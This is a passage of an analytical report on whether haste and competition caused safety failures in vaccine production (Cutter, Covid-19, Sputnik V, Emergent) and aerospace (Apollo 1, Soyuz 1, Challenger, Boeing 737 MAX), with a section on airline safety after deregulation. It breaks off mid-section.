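Formaldehyde reacts with a virus's proteins and genetic material. After enough treatment the virus can't multiply, but its outer shell stays similar enough to the original to train the immune system. Too little treatment leaves live virus, and too much can make the vaccine useless.

Salk expected the amount of live virus to fall by the same proportion in each equal period. A manufacturer could then measure the early decline, calculate when almost none would be left and continue past that point as a safety margin. Suppose a litre starts with 10 billion infectious particles and loses 90% of those remaining each day. One particle is left after ten days, and only one in every thousand litres after 13 days.

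The calculation fails if some particles are harder to reach. Virus particles can clump together or stick to fragments of the cells they grew in, and this shields them from the formaldehyde. If one particle in a million is protected this way, 10,000 infectious particles per litre could remain on the thirteenth day. Officials who questioned the manufacturers in May 1955 learned that tests had often found live virus after the treatment should have destroyed it all.

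The safety tests were poor at detecting small amounts of live virus. For example, if 50 infectious particles are scattered through a 100-litre batch, enough for 100,000 doses of one cubic centimetre, a half-litre sample has a 78% chance of containing none of them. The monkey test was also less sensitive than the cell-culture test.

Officials were even less likely to notice the problem because manufacturers sent them records only of lots they wanted to sell. A company could discard several lots containing live virus and submit the next one without mentioning the failures. The regulator therefore saw only the successes, which is the reverse of the problem with accident histories.

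The government never found out exactly what went wrong at Cutter. According to Time, a later federal investigation traced the abnormal number of cases to six of the company's 17 lots and found live virus in three of the six. The investigators ruled out contamination after manufacture and blamed "inadequate inactivation" of the virus. The government's own safety tests had missed the problem because of "fundamental weaknesses".

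### How much the hurry explains

Treanor's (2006) review of Paul Offit's book *The Cutter Incident* attributes the outbreak to several causes acting together. Haste affected some of them more than others.

Salk's theory of inactivation would have been dangerous even without the rush. There was also a warning in March 1954, when government tests found live virus in two of the first six lots of trial vaccine. Two more lots failed the manufacturers' tests. The charity's advisers delayed the trial by four weeks, and the next batches passed. A longer period of small-scale production might have shown that the problem remained.

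The weak federal inspection is harder to blame on a shortage of time in April 1955. Officials had drafted the rules 11 months earlier and had visited every factory. They could have asked manufacturers about discarded lots at any point, and the manufacturers provided that information when asked at a two-day meeting in May. But the officials worked in a single laboratory inside a research institute, and the manufacturers had taken the vaccine from experiment to mass production with what the Public Health Service called "unprecedented rapidity".

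Once the vaccine was on sale, expanded production also exposed children to doses from Cutter, Wyeth and Pitman-Moore, which had not supplied the trial. That trial's vaccine came only from Parke Davis and Eli Lilly, partly to reduce variation between manufacturers. Both had been working with Salk since 1953.

There is little sign that competition between the companies caused the accident. The deadline came from the polio season and a frightened public. The charity had ordered up to 27 million doses in August 1954 to keep five manufacturers in production, and the government licensed all the companies on the same day, so a company gained almost nothing by being first. The other companies worked under the same pressure and rules without causing a clear outbreak, although a few cases pointed to one lot from Wyeth.

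The new safety measures did cause delays. Under the revised rules, manufacturers had to test larger samples at two stages, one of them after the vaccine was in its final containers, and the government stationed a scientist at each of the six companies. Vaccination resumed, but supplies ran well behind the original plan.

### How Covid-19 vaccine developers saved time

A vaccine normally takes about ten years or longer to develop, according to *COVID-19* (2020), a report by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office. Americans first received a Covid-19 vaccine outside a trial on 14 December 2020, less than a year after work on it began.

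Developers usually test a vaccine on people in three phases. Phase 1 looks for obvious dangers in fewer than 100 volunteers, phase 2 studies the response and common side effects in up to several hundred, and phase 3 compares the vaccine with a placebo in a much larger group. Companies normally finish and review one phase before paying for the next, because they lose most of the money if the vaccine fails.

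GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes what changed under the US programme of that name, which supported six vaccines:

- Companies started phase 3 while they were still following the phase 1 volunteers. One company took three weeks to review its phase 2 results and prepare for phase 3, instead of the usual six months.
- They used earlier safety data from other vaccines built with the same technology.
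- At least half began phase 1 before completing certain animal studies, which they ran at the same time or replaced with data from similar vaccines.
- Five of the six began large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccine worked, partly at the government's expense.

Overlapping the phases saves time without removing a test, but it carries some risk because more volunteers receive the vaccine before anyone knows how the first group fares in the long run. All six companies collected initial safety data from a small group before exposing thousands of people. Early manufacturing risks money rather than patients, since a company can throw the doses away if the trial fails. By the end of 2020, the US government had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing the vaccines, so companies could save months without having to cut safety work.

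The phase 3 trials were large even by normal standards:

| Vaccine | Phase 3 began | Volunteers | First US emergency authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer–BioNTech | 27 July 2020 | About 43,500 | 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | 27 July 2020 | About 30,400 | 18 December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | 21 September 2020 | About 44,000 | 27 February 2021 |

The pandemic itself shortened these trials, because volunteers caught the virus quickly. In the Pfizer–BioNTech trial, 162 people in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccinated group fell ill with Covid-19. The groups were almost the same size, so the vaccine prevented 95% of cases (1 − 8/162).

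The companies also paused trials when they saw a possible danger. AstraZeneca did so in September 2020 after a British volunteer became seriously ill, and its American trial did not resume for nearly seven weeks, although its competitors kept going.

### What the trials missed

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had taken over vaccine regulation, authorised the first two vaccines after following the volunteers for a median of about two months. A full licence usually requires at least six months. GAO notes that most side effects appear within a month and a half, but the shorter period left more uncertainty about rare or delayed harm.

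Doctors found several rare side effects after vaccination began. By January 2021 they had reported 11.1 severe allergic reactions per million doses of the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine and 2.5 per million doses of Moderna's. Both vaccines also caused some cases of heart inflammation, mainly in young men. By June 2021, the United States had recorded about 41 cases per million second doses in males aged 12 to 29. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine caused a dangerous clotting disorder in about three people per million, and nine Americans had died of it by March 2022. The FDA then restricted the vaccine's use.

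A slower trial of the same size would probably not have prevented these harms. If a side effect strikes three people in a million, the chance of even one case among 22,000 vaccinated volunteers is about 6%. Johnson & Johnson's trial did include one clotting case, but that wasn't enough to establish that the vaccine was responsible. Following the volunteers for years wouldn't have helped much, because the clots appeared within weeks of the injection. Only a far larger trial, or monitoring of the public, could have detected the clots reliably.

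### Nine companies promise to wait

In the summer of 2020, many people worried that politicians would force a vaccine through before the trials had finished. President Donald Trump had said one might be ready before the election on 3 November. On 8 September the heads of nine competing companies, including AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson, Moderna and Pfizer, published a joint pledge. Dyer's *Covid-19*, a news story in the medical journal *BMJ*, presented the pledge as a promise not to give in to political pressure.

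The companies promised to apply for approval or emergency authorisation only after a phase 3 trial had demonstrated safety and efficacy. According to the full text of the pledge, which Pfizer published, the trial also had to meet the requirements of expert regulators such as the FDA.

This looks like the pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which each firm holds back because it expects its rival to do the same. But the companies gave up little, since the FDA already required large trials. In October the FDA also told them to follow at least half of their volunteers for two months after the final dose before applying, which made an application before the election impractical. Pfizer applied on 20 November, after its phase 3 results. The pledge had no penalties and set no date. It was mainly useful in case the FDA was weakened, because it would have embarrassed any company that took advantage.

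### Russia approves first

On 11 August 2020 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia had become the first country to approve a Covid-19 vaccine, which the Gamaleya Institute in Moscow had developed. Tétrault-Farber and Soldatkin (2020), in *Putin hails new Sputnik moment*, report that human testing had lasted less than two months. The vaccine was named Sputnik V after the first satellite, and Russian officials compared its approval to their success in the space race.

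Scientific American's *Russia’s Fast-Track Coronavirus Vaccine Draws Outrage over Safety* reported that when Russia authorised its Covid-19 vaccine, only 76 volunteers had received it, the developers had published no results, and the phase 3 trial had not taken place. Svetlana Zavidova, who headed an association of clinical trial organisers in Russia, called it "ridiculous" to authorise a vaccine on such data and doubted that the country's monitoring would detect side effects well. Officials planned to vaccinate health workers and teachers first, and said that 20 countries had asked for a billion doses.

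Sputnik V is the clearest case here of a race changing a safety decision. The government valued being first, and the regulator that approved the vaccine belonged to the same state that had developed and promoted it. No disaster is known to have followed. In February 2021 the developers reported 91.6% efficacy in a phase 3 trial of about 20,000 people, although other scientists questioned the data. A good result doesn't prove that skipping a test was safe, because the risk may simply not have materialised. But if Cutter counts as evidence that haste causes accidents, Sputnik V should also be counted, as a hurried vaccine with no known accident.

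### Contamination in Baltimore

Emergent BioSolutions made vaccine ingredients for AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson at its Bayview factory in Baltimore. The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis described what happened there in *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022). The report, written by staff for two Democratic committee heads, criticises the Trump administration's choice of contractor, but much of its evidence consists of the companies' own emails and records.

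Federal inspectors found poor training and weak protection against contamination at Emergent's factory in April 2020, before the government awarded the company a $628 million contract. In June the FDA told Emergent that it did not consider the factory ready for commercial production. Emergent began producing AstraZeneca's vaccine in late July without fixing all the faults. Shortly before production began, an AstraZeneca employee wrote to express concern about starting so soon.

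Microbes began contaminating batches that autumn. AstraZeneca sent experts, who identified poor cleaning as one of the causes. In March 2021 Johnson & Johnson tested a batch of its vaccine and got an abnormal result. Further tests traced it to the virus used in AstraZeneca's vaccine. Both vaccines use modified viruses that can't multiply in the body, so a contaminated dose would probably have been much less dangerous than one containing live poliovirus.

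An FDA inspection report published by the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis contains clues about how the virus spread. Emergent thought the most likely source was a batch of the liquid in which cells grow. A worker who weighed ingredients for that liquid had also entered the AstraZeneca area the same day, and there was no record of the required shower. Security cameras showed other employees carrying unsealed bags of waste from that area through a warehouse, where the bags touched supplies for making vaccine. Between 19 January and 21 February, more than a dozen people regularly crossed between the two production areas on the same day, but the log listed only three showers.

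The losses continued after the discovery. The figures below count doses that the discarded ingredients could have made, not filled vials:

| Reason for the loss | Doses |
|---|---|
| Failed or abandoned batches, late 2020 to early 2021 | 240 million |
| AstraZeneca ingredients that expired in quarantine | 60 million |
| Failed or abandoned batches after production resumed in August 2021 | 90 million |
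| Remaining batches from that period, condemned in 2022 | 135 million |
| **Total** | **525 million** |

The last item comes from an August update by the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2022). Emergent disputed that it had hidden its failures, telling Good Morning America that it and Johnson & Johnson had themselves reported the single cross-contaminated batch to the FDA.

Haste clearly contributed. Emergent relied on temporary workers with little pharmaceutical experience, and FDA inspectors found that the building could not decontaminate its waste quickly enough. In its reply to the FDA, which the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis also released, Emergent acknowledged that "rapidly scaling up production" was difficult but said it could achieve both speed and quality.

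But the trouble started before the pandemic. Emergent's head of manufacturing wrote in June 2020 that he had been warning senior executives about the company's quality systems for a few years. By August 2021 Emergent had stopped production for nearly four months to make repairs and had restarted with only Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. It lost all 15 batches it produced over the next six months, which competition between the two vaccines can't explain.

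Even the cross-contamination resulted more from a shortage of factories than from rivalry. It could not have happened if Emergent had made only one vaccine, but the government had encouraged both companies to use the site. Emergent may also have had less reason to be careful, since AstraZeneca paid it more than $21 million for 18 batches that failed.

FDA authorisation remained an effective safeguard even though the inspections were imperfect. The FDA gave Emergent some leniency in February 2021, and employees removed warning tags from two containers shortly before inspectors toured the factory. But the FDA had not authorised the factory to supply Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, according to PharmTech's *Emergent BioSolutions Hit with FDA Form 483*, so Emergent could not send finished doses to patients without the agency's approval. The FDA later released about 180 million doses made before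 the shutdown, after tests had found them safe.

### Where the time came from

| Case | What people hurried | Main check before public use |
|---|---|---|
| Cutter, 1955 | Mass production and release | Mostly the company's own records |
| Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna, 2020 | Gaps between trial phases, and manufacturing | Phase 3 trials and FDA review |
| Sputnik V, 2020 | Approval | Two small trials |
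| Emergent, 2020–21 | Start of production | Batch tests and FDA authorisation |

Trial size alone can't explain why the Covid-19 vaccines did better than Cutter's, because the polio vaccine had gone through an even larger trial. That trial tested Salk's recipe in batches that three laboratories had checked, so it could not show whether another company would follow the recipe successfully a year later. Emergent is therefore the closer comparison with Cutter. Both had serious manufacturing failures, but somebody outside Emergent's Baltimore factory tested the product and had the power to hold it back.

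Liability doesn't explain the difference either. A court made Cutter compensate its victims even though it had not been negligent, according to the online history *The Cutter Incident*. In 2020 an emergency declaration protected American vaccine makers from most lawsuits, except over wilful misconduct. The Covid-19 vaccine makers had a better safety record than Cutter despite having less to fear from the courts, although an accident could still have damaged their reputations.

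The better record may be due as much to science as to regulation. The Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna vaccines contain genetic instructions for a piece of the coronavirus rather than the virus itself, so a manufacturing error like Cutter's could not have given anyone Covid-19. Laboratories in 2020 could also detect contamination far more precisely than laboratories in 1955.

These cases also can't separate the effect of having a rival from the effect of urgency. A single company making a polio or Covid-19 vaccine would still have been in a hurry, and it might have faced more pressure to release doubtful batches because nobody else could have supplied the doses. In 2021, by contrast, the US government could shut down the Baltimore factory while Pfizer and Moderna kept delivering.

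## Aerospace programmes under schedule pressure: the Moon race, Challenger and the Boeing 737 MAX

In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union raced to land people on the Moon, and most of the prestige would go to whichever country arrived first. Three American astronauts died in January 1967, and a Soviet cosmonaut died that April. Neither country faced an epidemic or other emergency that could explain its hurry, so the effect of rivalry is easier to look for here than among vaccine makers.

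### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967 Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a launch inside an Apollo spacecraft in Florida. The launch, which would have been the programme's first with a crew, was less than a month away. A fire broke out in the cabin, which NASA had filled with pure oxygen at slightly more than atmospheric pressure. The cabin burst about 15 seconds after the crew reported the fire, and toxic gases killed all three men. The inner hatch opened inwards, so the rising pressure held it shut. Even without a fire, the crew would have needed at least 90 seconds to get out.

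In *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations*, NASA's Apollo 204 Review Board did not identify the source of the fire for certain, but thought an electrical arc near the floor was most likely. It found badly made and installed wiring, a corrosive, combustible coolant that often leaked, and a lot of flammable material near possible ignition sources. When the contractor, North American Aviation, delivered the spacecraft, 113 significant engineering changes were still outstanding.

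Managers had received several warnings. According to NASA's history *Chariots for Apollo*, a General Electric executive warned the spacecraft's programme manager in September 1966 that a fire could start on the ground. Three weeks before the accident, the medical director complained about hazardous materials in the cabin. A NASA team had also criticised North American's work in late 1965. *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport* reports the team's finding that the contractor's missed deadlines had already forced NASA to reschedule the whole programme.

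The deadline for the Moon landing was the end of 1969. President John F. Kennedy had set it in May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space.

The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968) blamed complacency rather than competition with the Soviet Union. NASA had used pure oxygen throughout its two earlier programmes, Mercury and Gemini, without a fatal fire. Hundreds of trained people, including the astronauts, failed to see that the test was dangerous. The senators wanted safety to come first, but they defended the 1969 target date for a Moon landing as a management tool, without which the programme would take longer and cost more. Two of them, Edward Brooke and Charles Percy, added that nobody should treat the date as "immutable".

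The journalist Eric Bergaust accused NASA of putting speed above safety. *Chariots for Apollo* replies that schedules were "not the whole story" and quotes Grissom as saying that the conquest of space was worth the risk of life. This reply is weak because an astronaut's willingness to take risks does little to explain why the wiring was bad.

Better evidence comes from James Webb, the head of NASA, whose testimony the Senate committee printed in a footnote. He said that the redesigned spacecraft drew partly on knowledge that NASA had before the fire but "could not incorporate without major change in the whole schedule". His example of a change was removing as much combustible material as possible, but it isn't clear from his testimony whether NASA knew how to do this before the fire. If it did, the deadline affected a decision that made the fire worse.

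Without a Soviet rival there would probably have been no 1969 deadline, and perhaps no Apollo programme. With more time, NASA might have finished the outstanding changes and cleared more flammable material from the cabin. It would probably still have chosen pure oxygen, which was simpler and lighter than a mixture of gases and which engineers believed was safer. It would probably also have rejected a quick-opening hatch, because it might open by accident in space. People outside Apollo also underestimated the danger of oxygen fires. Days after the Apollo fire, two airmen died in a fire in a pure-oxygen test chamber at an air force base in Texas.

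### Soyuz 1

The Soviet Union had fallen behind by 1967. It launched no cosmonauts for two years after March 1965, while NASA flew ten Gemini missions. It planned to respond with a new spacecraft, Soyuz. Two Soyuz craft would dock in orbit, and two cosmonauts would spacewalk from one to the other.

Asif Siddiqi's *Challenge to Apollo*, a history published by NASA, describes three uncrewed tests:

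| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| November 1966 | The spacecraft lost the fuel it used to steer, then strayed off course on its return and blew itself up |
| December 1966 | The launch failed, and an explosion killed one person and destroyed the launch pad |
| February 1967 | The capsule came down on the frozen Aral Sea with a hole in its base, which would have killed a crew |

The designers had never completed a fully successful test flight, yet most of the engineers consulted recommended going straight to a crewed one. At least three senior people objected at different stages, but the majority overruled them. On 14 April specialists reported at least 101 faults in the two spacecraft, according to The Space Review's *Fifty years later*, which draws on diaries and recordings of the mission's radio traffic.

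Vladimir Komarov took off alone in Soyuz 1 on 23 April. One of the two solar panels failed to open, leaving the spacecraft short of power, and two of its three systems for controlling its orientation malfunctioned. Officials cancelled the launch of the second spacecraft. Komarov managed to line up Soyuz 1 by hand and fire its engine to return to Earth, but the main parachute never came out and the capsule hit the ground at 144 km/h.

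The official inquiry blamed air pressure:

1. The main parachute was packed tightly in a cylinder set into the cabin. When the lid came off high in the atmosphere, the pressure inside the cylinder fell, while the cabin stayed at sea-level pressure.
2. The difference squeezed the cylinder and jammed the parachute inside. A smaller parachute, meant to pull out the main one, was not strong enough to free it.
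3. The reserve parachute then opened, but it tangled with the smaller one, which was still attached.

None of the three test flights could have revealed this fault. The first capsule blew up before it landed and the second never reached space. The third had a hole in its base, so the pressure inside and outside was equal. Four drop tests from aircraft had not revealed it either.

Some engineers blamed the factory instead. Boris Chertok, a senior designer, wrote that technicians had baked the capsule's protective coating without covering the parachute container, apparently because the covers weren't ready. This left the inside of the container rough and sticky. If he was right, haste may have caused the fatal defect directly, but factory workers disputed the story. The chief designer, Vasily Mishin, thought somebody had packed the parachute badly.

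### What the Moon race changed

Siddiqi concludes that Soviet leaders went ahead with Soyuz 1 mainly because they were so far behind the United States. But they also had their own dates to meet. May Day was a week away, and 1967 was the fiftieth anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. Smithsonian magazine's *The First Fatal Spaceflight* adds that the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev was about to attend a summit of communist countries and could have boasted of a success there. Mishin said in 1990 that officials had always pressed the engineers to hurry. He denied that this had caused mistakes, but he had a reason to deny it because he was one of the people responsible for the launch.

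The schedule affected the spacecraft's design. In August 1966 engineers realised that the hatch was barely wide enough for a cosmonaut in a spacesuit. Mishin refused to enlarge it on the first few spacecraft because that would have delayed them by months, so the designers moved the cosmonauts' life-support packs from their backs to their waists. This was a safety decision, but it had nothing to do with Komarov's death.

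The timing fits less well with the idea that the Americans forced the launch. NASA had stopped all crewed flights after the Apollo fire, and outside analysts expected a delay of at least a year, so Soviet managers had time for another test flight but didn't fly one. They may have seen a chance to overtake the United States, but the holiday and the summit would have given them a reason to hurry even if NASA had made no progress for years.

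Another uncrewed flight would probably have saved Komarov. Under both explanations for the jammed parachute, the second Soyuz had the same fault, so an uncrewed spacecraft with an airtight cabin would probably have crashed. Soyuz 1 is therefore the stronger of the two cases from 1967, because the race gave Soviet leaders a reason to skip a test that could have revealed the fatal defect. The race cannot explain the defect itself, and even the engineers who opposed the launch were worried about other parts of the spacecraft.

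Some popular stories about Soyuz 1 are much less reliable. The book *Starman*, by Jamie Doran and Piers Bizony, says that Gagarin sent the KGB a memo to stop the flight, that Komarov flew only to save Gagarin's life, and that Komarov died cursing the officials who had sent him. The often-repeated figure of 203 structural problems comes from the same account. *New Account of a Russian Cosmonaut's Death Rife with Errors* (Wolchover, 2011) reported that the new claims came from one former KGB officer whom historians could not verify. Komarov speaks calmly in the recordings, and nobody could have heard him during the fall because the antenna was in the lines of the parachute that never opened. One of the book's two writers, replying in SpaceNews, accepted that the book probably contained mistakes but maintained that political pressure had pushed the engineers too fast. Smithsonian magazine cites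 notes by Mishin suggesting that Komarov himself wanted to move on to crewed flights as soon as possible.

NASA later took a similar risk and succeeded. The schedule in the Senate committee's report includes a third uncrewed test of the Saturn V Moon rocket, using rocket 503. The second test, in April 1968, had violent vibrations and engine failures. NASA still dropped the third test and used rocket 503 to send three astronauts around the Moon that December on Apollo 8. The main reason was that the lunar lander was late, but American officials also feared that Soviet cosmonauts might fly around the Moon first. The crew returned safely, and the first landing followed in July 1969. A list of accidents would include Soyuz 1 but not Apollo 8, although managers skipped a test during the Moon race in both cases.

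### Challenger and the cold O-rings

By the 1980s the Moon race was over, but NASA still had a demanding goal of 24 space shuttle flights a year. Europe's Ariane rocket competed with the shuttle for satellite customers, but no prize depended on launching first on a particular day. On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after take-off, killing all seven people on board.

The fault was in one of the two booster rockets, which the company Morton Thiokol built in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments. When the booster ignited, its casing swelled and the gap at the joint widened, so the rings had to move quickly to keep it sealed. Cold rubber is stiff and reacts slowly, as Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* explains. Hot gas escaped through the joint and destroyed the shuttle.

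NASA had long known that the joint was a weak point. Since 1982 it had classed the O-rings as parts with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after finding damage to a second O-ring on an earlier flight, NASA imposed a constraint that should have stopped further launches until the problem was resolved. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, waived it six times in a row. The senior officials who approved Challenger's last flight did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

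On 27 January forecasters expected the temperature to fall to about −8°C overnight. Thiokol's engineers were worried and held two telephone conferences with NASA that evening. They recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. NASA managers questioned their evidence. Thiokol's managers then asked for a private discussion and reversed the recommendation, although their engineers still objected. Stanley Reinartz, a NASA manager, decided not to raise the matter with his superiors. The commission thought it "highly unlikely" that those superiors would have launched had they known all the facts.

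The engineers' evidence looked weaker than it was because the managers compared only the flights with O-ring damage, an error known as selection on the outcome. Those flights had taken place on both warm and cold days, so the managers saw no clear link to temperature and missed the danger. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, also counted the flights without damage. It found that all four launches at 63°F (17°C) or below had damaged O-rings, compared with only three of about 20 at 66°F (19°C) or above.

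### How a known fault becomes normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan disputed the common view that NASA's managers had knowingly risked seven lives to keep to their schedule. She had expected to find managers breaking rules, but the records and interviews suggested that they had mostly followed NASA's procedures and believed the launch was acceptably safe.

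Vaughan called the underlying process the normalization of deviance. The O-rings were not supposed to suffer any damage. When the first damaged ones came back, engineers investigated, found reasons to think there was still a margin of safety and approved the next flight. That flight also returned safely, which seemed to confirm their judgement. Each decision made slightly worse damage look acceptable, and after several years engineers had come to treat a serious fault as expected.

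Even Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers who argued hardest against the Challenger launch, had accepted the faulty joint at temperatures NASA had already tried. He told the commission that tests had shown an O-ring could keep its seal during the first 0.17 seconds of ignition, and that this had been his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in normal conditions. The Apollo engineers had similarly gained confidence in pure oxygen from earlier flights on which nothing caught fire.

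Vaughan's account is less convincing about the evening before the launch, when engineers gave a clear warning and their own managers overruled them. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol changed its recommendation to satisfy its major customer, an explanation closer to ordinary commercial pressure. The two explanations can both be true, since years of safe flights with damaged O-rings may have made it easier for Thiokol's managers to give NASA the answer it wanted.

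The disagreement matters for the claim about racing because Armstrong and colleagues' model assumes that teams know how much safety they are giving up for a better chance of winning. A larger penalty for accidents should make managers who knowingly take that risk more careful, but it won't affect people who no longer see the danger. Removing their rival may not make them notice it either.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, gave a more general explanation in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He described work as taking place within three limits, beyond which the organisation runs out of money, the staff have more work than they can manage, or an accident can happen. Managers cut costs to stay away from the first limit, and staff find easier ways to do the job to avoid the second. Both therefore tend to push the work towards the third. For example, a delivery company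 might plan tighter routes while its drivers stop checking their tyres, and neither change causes a crash immediately.

Backup protections can hide this drift, because breaking one precaution usually does no visible harm while the others hold. In Rasmussen's account, competition strengthens the pressure to cut costs, but a tight budget can do the same. The model can't be used to predict how quickly an organisation will drift or how much a rival will contribute to that drift, so it is more useful for explaining accidents than for forecasting them.

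Challenger is a clear case of schedule pressure contributing to an accident without a race. If Ariane had never existed, NASA would still have wanted more flights to justify the shuttle's cost, and Thiokol would still have wanted to keep its customer.

### Why Boeing updated the 737

The Boeing 737 MAX had a much more direct competitor. In December 2010 the European manufacturer Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its existing A320 airliner with new engines that would use about 15% less fuel. Airlines ordered hundreds of them at the Paris Air Show in June 2011. A month later American Airlines, long a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus. It also ordered 200 from Boeing, including 100 of a re-engined 737 that Boeing had not yet decided to build.

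Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, which would have taken years longer. In August 2011 it instead launched the 737 MAX, an update of the 737. This also suited airlines that already flew the 737, because their pilots would need little new training.

Boeing and Airbus both went on to sell thousands of aircraft, so their race was not winner-take-all. But delay was still costly for Boeing, because airlines usually keep a fleet for decades and a customer who chose Airbus in 2011 might not return for a generation.

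The 737 first flew in 1967 and sits close to the ground. The new engines were larger, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. In some steep manoeuvres, this made the nose rise more easily than the certification rules allowed. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved part of the tail to push the nose down.

MCAS relied on a sensor that measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres, and it acted only if it also received a signal from instruments measuring the forces on the aircraft. In 2016 Boeing extended it to lower speeds, removed the need for that second signal and let it move the tail about four times as far. The MAX had two angle sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight, so a faulty sensor could make the software push the nose down repeatedly,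 even after the pilots had corrected it. Boeing knew how to build a safer version, because it had already built a military tanker whose MCAS compared two sensors.

Boeing also had a financial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. It wanted existing 737 pilots to qualify for the MAX with a short computer course, and had agreed to give Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if Southwest's pilots needed simulator training. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the system.

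On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both cases MCAS acted on false readings from one sensor. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft after the two crashes.

### Who investigators blamed for the 737 MAX crashes

The main evidence about competition is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff. According to JURIST's summary, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), pressure to compete with the A320neo led Boeing to cut costs and keep production on schedule. But production pressure was only one of the report's five main themes. The others were faulty assumptions about the design and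 the pilots, a culture of concealment, conflicts of interest among Boeing employees who did safety checks for the FAA, and Boeing's influence over the regulator.

One of the faulty assumptions was that pilots would recognise and correct an MCAS failure within about four seconds. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. That finding should have led Boeing to redesign the system or train pilots to handle it.

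The FAA should have been an effective outside safeguard, since Boeing could not sell the MAX without its approval, but the agency left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020), FAA managers also overruled their technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet without a fix. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

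Other investigators paid less attention to the rivalry. Indonesia's transport safety committee listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash. Several concerned MCAS, but others did not involve Boeing. A repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor. The crew of the previous flight had faced the same fault and landed safely, but their report of it was incomplete. In their final report, Ethiopian investigators attributed the second crash to MCAS and false sensor data. American and French investigators agreed that MCAS was a cause but thought the report should have covered the crew's actions more fully.

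There was also disagreement about whether updating an old design had weakened the safety checks. A committee appointed by the US Department of Transportation concluded in 2020 that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not have made it safer. If the committee is right, Boeing's decision to update the 737, the one most clearly prompted by competition from Airbus, did not let the fault through.

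No inquiry measured how much the competition with Airbus raised the risk, but some of Boeing's decisions depended on it more than others:

| Decision | Would it probably have been different without Airbus? |
|---|---|
| Put new engines on the 737 in 2011 | Yes. Boeing could have waited or designed a new aircraft |
| Promise airlines that pilots could avoid simulators | Partly. Airlines would still have wanted cheap training, but could not have threatened to buy elsewhere |
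| Let MCAS rely on one sensor | Unclear. Using both would have taken extra work, but Boeing had done it before |
| Assume that pilots would react within seconds | Probably not. Boeing had made similar assumptions about earlier aircraft |

Competition from Airbus probably contributed to the crashes mainly through the first two decisions. Putting new engines on an old airframe created the need for MCAS, and the promise about training gave Boeing a reason to tell pilots and regulators as little as possible about it. Neither decision made the crashes inevitable. Boeing could have delivered the same aircraft at about the same time, without its most dangerous fault, by using two sensors and giving pilots a proper warning.

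The A320neo, which came out of the same competition, entered service in January 2016 and had no fatal crashes before regulators grounded the MAX three years later. Airbus had moved first and Boeing was trying to catch up, so the difference is consistent with Stafford and colleagues' prediction that a capable laggard takes the greater risk. But the A320 also stands higher off the ground than the 737, which made it easier to fit larger engines. Two aircraft are too few to separate these explanations. Airline accident rates also continued to fall in the decades after deregulation increased competition among United States airlines.

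## Industries where competition did not bring more accidents

Until 1978 the federal Civil Aeronautics Board controlled US airlines' fares and routes. Congress then let airlines compete on price and enter each other's markets, and critics warned that cheap fares would leave too little money for maintenance and training. Airlines competing for passengers are not usually in a race, but price competition still gives managers a reason to save time and money on safety. If every kind of competition caused accidents, accidents should have become more common after 1978.

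### Airlines after deregulation

*Fear of Flying* (Rose, 1991), a review of research on airline safety, reports that US airlines had 54% fewer accidents per flight in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before. More passengers were changing planes at hubs, but allowing for the extra flights only reduces the improvement to 52%.

Accident rates had been falling since the 1950s, so they might have fallen faster without deregulation. Rose extended the 1955–77 trend into later years and found that the actual rates stayed close to it. They were slightly above it from 1987 to 1990, but four years are too few to distinguish a real change from chance. Deregulation therefore didn't have a large harmful effect, although it could have had a small one.

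Equipment failures also caused a smaller share of airline accidents after deregulation. If airlines had neglected maintenance, that share should have grown. The economists Clinton Oster and Kurt Zorn found that accidents starting with an equipment failure fell by 71% between 1970–78 and 1979–85, compared with 54% for all accidents. A study of 42 jet engines at seven airlines found that the airlines waited longer between workshop visits after deregulation, but the engines were no more likely to shut down.

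The evidence on new airlines is less reassuring. Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins calculated the risk of death for a passenger on a domestic jet flight:

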